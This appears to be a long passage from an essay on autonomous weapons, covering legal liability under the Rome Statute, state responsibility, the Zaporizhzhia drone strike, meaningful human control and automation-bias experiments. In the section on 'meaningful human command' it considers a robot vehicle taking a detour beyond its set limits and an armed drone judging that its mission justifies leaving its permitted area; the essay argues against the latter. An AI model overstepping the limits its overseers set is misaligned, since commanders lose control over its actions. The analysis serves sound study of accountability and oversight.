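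The theorem does not show which condition to give up, and the philosophers above have in effect made different choices. Simpson and Müller let some blame go unassigned, while Champagne and Tonkens let a general bear blame for harm no one could have foreseen. Giving up the last condition seems the most acceptable choice, since we already do so for harm from freak floods and properly performed operations. The theorem may not cover the simplest autonomous weapons, because a drone with no antenna exchanges nothing with its operators after launch, so there is no loop between them during the attack.

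### Weapons that learn after launch

Whether unpredictability excuses anyone depends partly on whether the weapon keeps learning. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes static systems, which learn from a fixed set of training data, from systems that keep updating after deployment. According to the article, neither the Zaporizhzhia strike nor the reported attack by ten Ukrainian drones was a case of military AI adapting to battlefield data. Matthias's third premise, about machines that learn during use, therefore does not apply to the autonomous weapons reported so far.

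These weapons are still unpredictable in the weaker sense that any trained classifier is. But testers can count a classifier's mistakes, and the results remain useful because the network stays the same. Matthias himself wrote that people can learn what a finished network does only by testing it, and that even testing cannot fully check one that keeps changing. The main danger with a fixed network is that the battlefield differs from the test, with snow on the ground or sheeting around the tanks. A commander can find out which conditions the testers covered and compare them with those on the battlefield, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly a reason for the commander to take care and only occasionally an excuse.

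Armies have reason to want a weapon that keeps learning after launch, since enemies keep changing their camouflage. But the enemy could also choose what it learned. If tanks regularly hid among ambulances, the weapon might come to treat ambulances as a sign of tanks. Tests would also lose much of their value, because a clean record would be much weaker evidence about the weapon a month later than about the version tested.

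Even when a weapon can learn, it is hard to find a death for which nobody is responsible. If the engineers can show that learning will change the weapon only within safe limits, its behaviour is predictable enough to hold them and the commander to a standard. If they cannot show this, whoever launches it among people wrongly gambles with their lives and is responsible for doing so. A death is a tragedy for which nobody is responsible only if good evidence suggested that the limits would hold and they did not. If the same weapon failed in this way again, somebody would be at fault.

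In practice, armies may prefer to collect data from each flight, retrain the software at a base and load the new version onto every drone. The weapon would then learn between attacks rather than during them, and a person would have to release each update and could repeat the old tests first. If an army updates its drones every night and skips the tests to save time, it makes its own weapons unpredictable, and the officer who approved the schedule is a good candidate to hold responsible for any wrongful deaths that result.

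## The legal liability of operators, commanders and states

To convict someone of a war crime, a court must find that the person committed a prohibited act, such as directing an attack at civilians, with the state of mind (*mens rea*) that the crime requires. The most influential version of these rules is in the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC). An officer who sends out drones with untested software may deserve blame for the deaths that follow without being guilty of a war crime.

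Article 30 of the Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked this state of mind. A gunner who destroys a bus because he sincerely believes it is a troop carrier has therefore not committed the crime of attacking civilians, even if a more careful gunner would have noticed the difference.

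Paola Gaeta, cited in Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, considers it unclear whether an attack that results from a failure of an autonomous weapon's AI counts as the act of the user or commander. The US government sees the machine as a means of carrying out what people intend. Its delegates at the UN talks, quoted in Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021), said the key issue was ensuring that machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders and the operators". The Pentagon's law of war manual states that the rules on attacks impose duties on people, not weapons.

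The US position seems right about the act, since launching a drone is as much an act as firing a shell. If the drone crosses a ridge and attacks a village that nobody had in mind, it is more natural to say that the operator did not intend the attack than that the operator did nothing. But this does not settle whether the operator committed a crime, because people can break a duty to attack lawfully without having the state of mind that a crime requires.

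### Deliberate attacks on civilians

An officer who programs a drone to attack anybody who walks through a market commits a war crime, even though the software picks the victims. The crime is directing an attack at civilians, so a prosecutor does not have to show that the officer had a particular person in mind. The Statute also covers people who commit a crime through somebody else, even if that person is not criminally responsible, but the prosecutor would not need this rule because the drone is the officer's weapon. The officer would still be guilty if the drone missed, since this crime does not require anyone to die.

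A soldier who launches the drone on the officer's orders is usually guilty too. Under Article 33, an order excuses a soldier only if the soldier was legally obliged to obey it, the soldier did not know it was unlawful, and it was not "manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. A soldier ordered to attack civilians in a market must therefore refuse or risk prosecution.

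This rule works less well when the soldier can't see what the order means. An operator ordered only to launch a drone towards a certain map square, who has never seen its target list, may have a good defence. The court would then have to look for whoever wrote the list or gave the order. An army that hides the target list from its operators protects them from prosecution, but also takes away their chance to refuse an unlawful order.

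### When the operator only foresaw a risk

Most of the difficult cases involve people who knew that civilians might die but did not want them to. The table shows roughly how two international courts have treated the crime of attacking civilians.

| The attacker's state of mind | Usual term | Enough at the ICC? | Enough at the Yugoslavia tribunal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to hit civilians | Direct intent | Yes | Yes |
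| Did not want to, but was virtually certain it would happen | Indirect intent | Disputed for this crime | Yes |
| Knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | Recklessness | No | Yes |
| Did not think of the risk, but should have | Negligence | No | No |

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the broader view in the case of Stanislav Galić, the general who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. In 2003 it held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians does so "wilfully", the word that the relevant treaty uses. (The evidence against Galić went well beyond recklessness, and the appeals judges later raised his sentence from 20 years to life.)

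The ICC has moved in the other direction, towards a stricter test of intent. In 2007, at an early stage of the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, its judges interpreted Article 30 to include some people who foresee a risk and accept it. Judges in another case rejected this interpretation in 2009, and in 2014 the appeals judges in Lubanga's case required virtual certainty that the crime would result. For the crime of attacking civilians, Bo cites a 2008 decision that required direct intent.

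The difference could decide many cases about autonomous weapons. Suppose a commander knows that 30% of a weapon's strikes are wrong, as at the looser threshold in the earlier example, and launches one drone at a town for no good reason. If it hits a bus, the Yugoslavia tribunal could probably have convicted the commander, but the ICC probably could not, because a 30% chance is far from virtual certainty.

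If the commander launches 20 such drones, and their errors are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one strike will be wrong. A prosecutor could argue that the commander was virtually certain to hit an unlawful target. The defence would answer that foreseeing civilian deaths is different from making civilians the object of the attack. Otherwise every commander who lawfully bombs a barracks, knowing that a civilian next door will probably die, would be guilty of attacking civilians. No court has had to choose between these arguments in a case involving an autonomous weapon.

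Launching an attack while knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm is a separate war crime. It covers a commander who has seen the weapon's error rates and knows the town under attack, but not one who merely suspects that the weapon is unreliable.

Judges can also infer intent from the choice of weapon. In May 1995 Milan Martić, the leader of a breakaway Serb region in Croatia, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb that killed seven people. At that range the rockets were too inaccurate to hit a particular target. The Yugoslavia tribunal took their use against a crowded city as evidence that the attack was directed at civilians, and sentenced him to 35 years for this and other crimes. A commander who sends a weapon with a nearly random classifier into a city might face the same inference, though it would be much harder to draw if the classifier were right 70% of the time.

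The case for punishing recklessness seems stronger than the case against it. Autonomous weapons turn many decisions about whom to attack into decisions about how much risk to accept, so a law that punishes only intent will leave much of the worst conduct unpunished. The best argument against punishing recklessness is that almost every attack in a town puts civilians at risk, and courts would have to decide afterwards which risks were justified, perhaps with too little allowance for what the commander knew. But judges already make this kind of assessment when they decide whether civilian harm was clearly excessive, and recklessness covers only risks that the accused actually knew about.

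The ICC's approach also gives commanders a perverse incentive to avoid learning how a weapon behaves. A commander who reads in the test reports that the weapon often attacks surrendering soldiers may have enough knowledge to be convicted, while one who never asks probably does not, however blameworthy it is not to ask.

National courts can be stricter. American military law, for example, punishes involuntary manslaughter through culpable negligence and dereliction of duty. But these laws only help if a country is willing to prosecute its own soldiers and impose serious penalties. The Marine who led the squad at Haditha pleaded guilty in 2012 to negligent dereliction of duty and served no time in prison.

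### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Many lawyers hope to avoid the problem of intent by relying on command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for crimes they failed to prevent. Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires a prosecutor to show that:

1. The accused was a military commander, or effectively acted as one, and had effective control over the forces involved.
2. Those forces committed a crime that the ICC can try.
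3. The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it.
4. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crime, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.
5. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Article 28 is an attractive basis for holding commanders liable because it covers what they "should have known", so a commander who never asked for the test results could be liable. The Lieber Institute argues at one point that deploying a weapon with foreseeable and serious targeting defects could therefore create liability for war crimes.

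Command responsibility applies only if the weapon counts as part of the commander's "forces" and can itself commit a crime. A commander has considerable control over a drone before launch and could ground it. But a drone has no intent or knowledge, so it can't commit a crime under Article 30, and referring it for prosecution makes no sense. Article 22 also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. The title of lawyer Alessandra Spadaro's 2023 article on the subject, *A Weapon Is No Subordinate*, seems to be the right reading. The Lieber Institute's article also describes command responsibility as "scarcely applicable" to weapons that operate independently.

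A commander can still be liable for crimes that drone operators commit. If operators have been deliberately sending drones against civilian buses, and the commander should have known this from earlier strikes, Article 28 applies as usual. If the operators were only reckless, they may not have committed a crime that the ICC can try. In that case the commander isn't liable under Article 28 either, however negligent, because the article relaxes the mental requirement only for the commander, not for whoever committed the underlying crime.

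These cases are difficult to win even when the troops are human. The ICC convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 of failing to control militiamen who had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. In 2018 the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little a commander in another country could do. Commanders of long-range drones could make a similar argument, though it would be weaker if they could have stopped the launches with a phone call.

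Lawmakers could close this gap by making it a crime to deploy a weapon when the commander should have known that it would probably attack civilians. This would punish commanders for their own negligence, so the law would not have to treat the drone as a soldier.

### Programmers, makers and weapon reviewers

A programmer who deliberately trains a drone to attack ambulances, for an army that plans to use it that way, can be guilty of a war crime without going near the front. The Rome Statute makes anyone who provides the means for a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it criminally liable. It also applies to people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime while knowing what the group intends. The second rule matters more for engineers, because a prosecutor need not prove that they shared the army's aims.

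National law offers a precedent for prosecuting suppliers. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes because he had sold Saddam Hussein's government chemicals for mustard gas, knowing what they were for. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because it could not establish that he knew of any genocidal intent. A company that sells general-purpose computers without knowing who will end up with them is in a very different position. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers in the Zaporizhzhia drones. According to the Hindustan Times, Nvidia told the New York Times that it designs the minicomputers for civilian robotics and machine vision.

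Careless engineers are much harder to prosecute. Someone who mislabels training images does not intend to kill anybody, and years may pass between the mistake and the death. Bo expects courts to ask what harm the developer could have foreseen. She warns that with some kinds of AI it may be impossible to prove that a developer's particular choice caused a particular strike.

The ICC can try only human beings, so it cannot convict a company. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, objects that the text before diplomats in November 2026 also gave technology companies no responsibility, and calls for making them liable. Under ordinary product liability law, a family would only have to show that the product was defective, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a military contractor is generally protected if the government approved reasonably precise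 specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. This protects honest contractors, who arguably should not pay for the government's choices, but it leaves the family without compensation unless the government itself pays.

States are supposed to catch defective weapons before anyone uses them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Heller argues that states must not leave this review to companies with a financial interest in the answer. Russia is a party to the treaty. The US is not, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

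The duty to review weapons is weak in practice because each state reviews its own, need not publish the result, and faces no set penalty for a careless review. Gaeta suggests that officials could be criminally responsible for a serious failure to determine whether a weapon is illegal. This is plausible for an official who approves a weapon knowing that it cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. But an official who overlooks a flaw lacks intent, like the careless engineer.

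A single review is also of little use if the software keeps changing. Adding "propane tank" to a drone's list of targets changes what the drone attacks much more than fitting a larger battery does. It would make sense to require a new review whenever an update adds a class of target or substantially changes error rates.

### What states owe

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Under the law of state responsibility, which the Rome Statute expressly leaves intact, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The state must then make reparation, which can include compensation.

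A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if they disobey orders. The Lieber Institute thinks it is difficult to attribute a weapon's acts to a state when the weapon behaves unpredictably without specific human direction, but this is unconvincing when soldiers launched the weapon. It is harder to establish whether the state broke a rule. An army that takes every feasible precaution and has good reason to believe it is attacking a tank may not have broken the law of war if the tank turns out to be a bus. A state can therefore be held responsible without anyone finding a guilty person, but not for every wrongful death.

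Victims also struggle to enforce a state's liability. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Germany was immune from claims in Italian courts over atrocities that German forces committed in the Second World War. The Lieber Institute points out that even where a court will hear a case, the weapon's design and training data may be classified, so a victim's family cannot show what went wrong.

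In *War Torts* (2022), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes a way around these problems by making states pay for injuries to civilians in armed conflict, whether or not the attack was unlawful. She writes that the law of armed conflict "has a built-in accountability gap", because nobody has to pay for civilian harm that is lawful but unintended. Under her proposal, families would need to prove that a state's forces caused the harm, but not that anybody was at fault.

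Holding states liable without proof of fault would suit autonomous weapons particularly well, since a victim's family would not have to find out what the classifier had detected. It would also give armies a reason to care about errors for which nobody could be prosecuted. In the earlier threshold example, the looser setting hits 10 more military targets than the stricter one, but also 15 more non-military objects. If the state paid $1 million for each wrong strike, the looser setting would cost it an additional $15 million. The state would then choose that setting only if it valued each additional military target at more than $1.5 million.

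Payments would not deter a rich army that values its targets more than the money, and they can't replace punishment when somebody deliberately attacks civilians. Paying for lawful harm might also burden a country defending itself, particularly if the invader hides among civilians. A fund could reduce that burden by making the aggressor reimburse the defender, but only if the aggressor accepted the system or lost the war. The most serious obstacle is probably that states would have to agree to the system, and those that expect to do the most bombing have the least reason to agree.

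### Heller and Bo on mistakes in war

The gap Crootof describes existed long before autonomous weapons, and Heller used a similar fact to defend them. In *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argued that nobody is criminally responsible when a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions, or when a soldier attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank. An accountability gap therefore counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. He expected machines to misidentify fewer targets, which would make the gap smaller.

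The 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, supports Heller's description of existing law. An American gunship crew mistook the hospital, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, for a building the Taliban had captured, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none, and the general in charge said the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

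Bo accepts that courts rarely punish such mistakes but denies that this is inevitable. She thinks it partly reflects a lack of political will and the belief that some harm to civilians is unavoidable. Calling something a mistake can hide failures that the military could have corrected. She also objects to the "humans vs. machines" comparison, because armies mostly use the two together. Programmers choose target classes, labellers sort the images, software proposes targets and officers approve them, so their errors compound.

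Kunduz also supports Bo's argument, although the gunship was not autonomous. Its targeting system directed the crew to an empty field, so they looked for the nearest building that matched the description they had, and found the hospital. It would be hard to say whether to count the 42 deaths as human error or machine error. Bo also asks how anyone could compare the two error rates without good figures for human targeting mistakes. Heller answered in May 2025 that psychologists have studied how people make decisions under stress, and that there are extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. Those statistics are useful, but they don't measure how often soldiers choose the wrong target.

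Heller and Bo are also measuring different things. Suppose that soldiers wrongly kill 100 civilians, 20 of them deliberately, while autonomous weapons in the same war would wrongly kill 40, all by mistake. The number of deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible falls from 80 to 40, but their share of all wrongful deaths rises from 80% to 100%. Heller is right to care more about the number, since accountability exists largely to prevent deaths. But the example assumes that all 40 deaths were unavoidable mistakes, and Bo gives good reasons to investigate before accepting that.

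Bo expects prosecutors to rely increasingly on omissions, such as a supervisor's failure to stop an attack, and on whether people could foresee the risk. This would be sensible, although at the ICC it would probably require a change to the Statute or a reversal by the appeals judges. It could also lead courts to blame the wrong person. Bo notes that after accidents involving automated aircraft, people have tended to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control.

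### Who could be liable for the Zaporizhzhia strike

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, and observes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". On the known facts, probably nobody intended the deaths, so a charge of deliberately killing those three people would be weak. But the ICC can also try people for intentionally directing attacks at civilian objects, a crime that does not require anyone to die or the weapon to hit what its users aimed at. If the petrol station was a civilian object and the people who sent the drones knew it, they committed that crime by launching the attack.

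Russia could argue that the station was a lawful target. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026) quotes the defence expert Viktor Kevliuk, who says Ukrainian troops rely "heavily" on commercial stations to refuel light vehicles and generators. A station loses its protection if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. The front line was 14 km away, so soldiers may well have been refuelling there.

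But Kevliuk himself thinks the campaign is aimed primarily at civilians. A group that investigates war crimes counted 66 Russian attacks on Ukrainian petrol stations in June 2026, up from 15 in May, and in July a drone hit a station hundreds of kilometres from the fighting. It seems unlikely that anyone checked how soldiers were using each of these stations. The military advantage may also have been small, since the main fuel tanks are underground and replacing the pumps typically costs $20,000 to $30,000. Yet the attackers could expect people to be at a petrol station during the day. Главком reports that a woman and an 11-year-old boy were among those wounded at Zaporizhzhia's stations on 6 July.

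In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and officers over strikes on Ukraine's power grid. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that even where an installation might have been a military target, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive.

| Possible defendant | Strongest basis for liability | Important missing facts |
|---|---|---|
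| Operator | Knowingly launching an attack on a civilian object | Who launched the drone, whether that person knew its target list, and what superiors had said about the station |
| Commander | Ordering the attack, or failing to stop operators from committing crimes | Who gave the order, and what the commander knew about earlier strikes |
| Programmer | Knowingly contributing to the unit's crimes | Who added propane tanks to the list, and whether they knew that civilian stations would be the targets |
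| Russia | An unlawful attack by its armed forces | How soldiers used the station, and whether Russia reviewed the weapon |

The main obstacle in each of these cases is that evidence of who was involved and what they knew is in Russia, where Ukrainian investigators cannot go. Russia is also not a member of the ICC and is very unlikely to hand over suspects. The drone's autonomy matters less, and the target list on its computer may be better evidence of what people meant to attack than investigators would have had from a drone flown by a pilot.

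Bo wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, and no such trial appears to have begun since. Главком reports that Ukrainian authorities opened a case after the 6 July attacks for violating the laws of war, combined with intentional killing. The New York Times published its findings about the software seven weeks later. Ukrinform's *Drone attack on Zaporizhzhia kills two, wounds seven* (2026) reports that the authorities had also opened a war crimes case over a drone attack on the city two weeks before the July attacks, so the July case seems to be a routine response to civilian deaths. No public report appears to name a suspect.

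The families may have a better chance of compensation. An international Register of Damage in The Hague accepts claims from people who have lost close relatives in Russia's attacks on Ukraine since February 2022. Because the invasion itself was unlawful, claimants do not have to prove that a particular strike broke the law of war or show whether a pilot or a classifier chose the target. This resembles Crootof's proposal but covers only the victims of an aggressor. In December 2025 more than 30 countries signed a convention to create a commission that would decide how much each claimant should receive, but Russia has shown no willingness to pay.

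## What human control requires of an operator

Suppose the drone over Zaporizhzhia had sent a picture of its target to an officer, who pressed "approve" a second later. Investigators would have had someone to charge, but it is much less clear that anyone would have controlled the attack.

Approvals like this fall between the two worries about armed machines. The officer decides to kill, so the machine does not choose alone. But if the officer approves whatever appears on the screen, the software has in effect picked the victim. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover this arrangement, because a person always gives the final order.

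### Tracking and tracing

People who want more than a signature usually ask for "meaningful human control", the standard that people must control the use of force in substance, not just in form. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) pointed out that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what this meant, and proposed two conditions for it.

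Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander uses software to find out whether children are at a target, the software must report children when they are there, and only then, across a wide range of circumstances. A good record is not enough to meet this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very well. Researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

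The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for those effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but think only the army is responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Then nobody meets the condition, and there is a responsibility gap even though everyone meant well.

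On this account, an operator whose job is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on" is present but not in control. A commander, however, can have control without approving each attack. Control does not make an attack right. A commander who uses a weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers, satisfies both conditions for control and is plainly guilty.

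A weakness of this definition is that tracking depends on whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about this. Two governments could therefore adopt their definition and still disagree about whether the same drone is under human control.

### Judgment and command

The US directive on autonomy in weapons, now under revision, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it.

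"Appropriate" is deliberately vague. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a defence against incoming drones may need less human input in the moment than a weapon circling over a city. That is sensible, and it would be hard to write one fixed rule for both. But "appropriate" sets no minimum, so it is hard to say what would violate it. At UN talks in March 2026, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care", which seems to describe the person's attitude more than their power over the weapon.

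Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose a third standard. They think control conflicts with the purpose of autonomous machines, because it slows the machines down and relies on radio links that an enemy can jam. Instead, commanders would treat machines somewhat like junior officers. The commander would state the mission's purpose, its limits and when to report back, and the machine would work out how to do it.

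This criticism applies to versions of human control that require somebody to watch and intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require that, so the criticism largely does not apply to their version.

The proposal's worked example is also a much easier case than a strike. A robot vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital, under orders to stay concealed and to consult the commander if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, the radio fails, and the vehicle takes the detour without consulting the commander. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, and it probably is, since the soldier needs surgery. But an armed drone that lost contact could similarly conclude that the purpose of its mission justified leaving the permitted area. A commander's limits matter most when nobody can reach the weapon, so a weapon, at least, should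 not be free to relax them.

### Ninety seconds to approve a strike

The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published a case that is useful for comparing the three standards. At 02:47 a commander receives a recommendation to strike. An ally supplied the software. The commander has never met the ally's analysts, who spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. The screen shows a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, including 30 seconds for the legal officer's advice. The commander asks the ally's intelligence staff one improvised question, then authorises the strike, which goes as planned.

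| Standard | What it asks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Did people exercise enough judgement for this system and mission? | Probably met, since a commander and a lawyer considered the strike |
| Meaningful human control | Would the answer have changed if the facts had, and does one person both understand the system and accept responsibility? | Probably not met, since the commander accepts responsibility but does not know how the software fails |
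| Meaningful human command | Did the commander set the purpose and limits for a system that had passed tests for this task? | Unclear, since it depends on what happened before 02:47 |

Now suppose the commander had tested the software for a month, confined it to a small area without civilians, and then let it strike without asking for approval. This would meet the standard of command and might meet that of meaningful human control, although nobody approved the particular strike. US policy could also allow it after senior review. A person's final approval of a strike is not decisive under any of the three. They differ mostly in how much weight they give to the commander's inability, in the original case, to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

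The Cove's article itself says the commander was lucky to have improvised the right procedure. If this approval meets the standard for human control, the standard doesn't require much of the person who gives the approval.

### Experiments on deference to machines

An operator's approval adds little control if people tend to accept whatever a machine proposes, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. The two best-known experiments on it in a military setting appeared in journals in 2024.

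In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues put volunteers through a simulated drone war after reminding them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, volunteers saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The volunteer could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

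| | First experiment, in a laboratory | Second experiment, online |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Volunteers deferred about as often to a projected robot as to one standing in the room, and only slightly less often to a plain machine that displayed its advice as text.

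The volunteers were less foolish than they look, though the numbers are alarming. When you disagree with someone about a question with two possible answers, you should switch only if they are right more often than you are. The volunteers could not know how often the robot was right, because nobody told them the results of earlier rounds. They were also unsure of themselves, and the robot said it was programmed for the task, though it could be wrong. The experiment did not include a human adviser, so it does not show that people defer to machines more than to confident strangers.

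*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the preprint of the other 2024 article, did include one. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the US, China and Russia. Respondents had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave a suggestion, which might be wrong, and respondents could change their answer.

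Participants switched 23% of the time. They switched most often for the human when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in training. The estimated chance of following the AI was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who know a little about AI may therefore be the most likely to over-rely on it, although the differences are small and switching was sometimes the right thing to do.

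### Volunteers and trained crews

Neither study tested people who select targets for a living. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin came closer by giving the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. On the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

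Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52%, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference persisted after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. However, the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

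The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials. This looks too high, because the AI was right in only about half of the trials, so people would have had to reject good advice nine times out of ten. The figure probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Still, people do sometimes ignore a machine that is right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the USS Vincennes' combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, and the crew overrode it.

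Real crews could do worse than volunteers in one respect. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people wrongly defer to a machine more often when it is consistently accurate. Volunteers are new to the machine, but a crew that has seen it get 500 targets right may check the next one less carefully. Crews also get tired and have superiors waiting for results. The experiments therefore make it likely that deference is a problem for crews too, but the percentages are not reliable estimates for an actual targeting cell.

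The two tasks also differed in whether people could check the advice, which may matter more than who took part. Holbrook's volunteers could not check the robot's answer because the symbol had vanished. On the easier rounds of the aircraft test, people could compare the picture with a guide, and they followed wrong advice much less often. The two rates are not directly comparable, since Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the robot disagreed. But the contrast suggests that giving operators a way to check advice may help more than telling them to be careful.

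When people recognise a moral question, they can also be suspicious of machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But a targeting recommendation looks like a fact about who is in a building rather than moral advice, even though someone has already chosen the confidence level at which the software lists a person.

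### Israel's Lavender system

The most disputed real example is Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army relied on Lavender's lists on a large scale. The 20-second reviews and 10% error rate mentioned earlier come from this reporting. The Lieber Institute adds that the rules reportedly allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking member of Hamas.

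The army acknowledged that Lavender existed but called the figures "baseless in fact". According to The Cove, the army described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said such systems were designed to help human analysts, not replace them. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Drawing on later reporting in the Washington Post, they say the army's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders would accept.

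The testimony of six officers who worked with the system is serious evidence, but outsiders cannot check their figures or the army's denial. Kahn and colleagues prefer the explanation that commanders knowingly accepted a low level of confidence. If so, the fault lies with the people who set the threshold rather than with hurried reviewers, but the people wrongly on the list are no safer.

If the reviews did take 20 seconds, lack of time is a poor excuse. The list reportedly contained 37,000 people, though that figure is disputed. Reviewing them all would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. An army at war could find the 26 people needed to do the longer reviews in a month, working eight hours a day. Some reviews would have to wait until soldiers had located the target, but reviewers can usually check earlier whether somebody is a fighter at all.

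Abraham's sources said reviewers often checked only whether the target was a man. If so, more time would not have helped much, because that check cannot catch the most likely serious mistake, which is the software identifying a civilian man as a fighter.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military's main targeting support system is Maven, which combines image recognition with other data to help people identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit of 20 people using Maven had, before 2026, matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven reportedly took minutes to give senior commanders information that used to take hours or days.

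Newsweek reported in November 2026 that the system had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, but the pace alone does not show that anyone was careless, because ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes for each target.

The strike on the school in Minab came on the first day of the war, and its cause is still disputed. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, besides the outdated intelligence mentioned earlier. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public does not know whether software proposed the school as a target, who approved the strike, or what that person saw.

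These gaps matter because the possible failures call for different remedies. If the file was out of date, an officer could have studied it for an hour and still approved the strike, so a recent photograph would have helped more than extra time. If someone raised a warning and others ignored it, the failure lay in how the organisation treated doubts. Automation bias would be the natural explanation only if a reviewer had good evidence but approved the target with little scrutiny.

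### The moral crumple zone

When details are missing, people may be inclined to blame whoever pressed the button. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, even if they had little control, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

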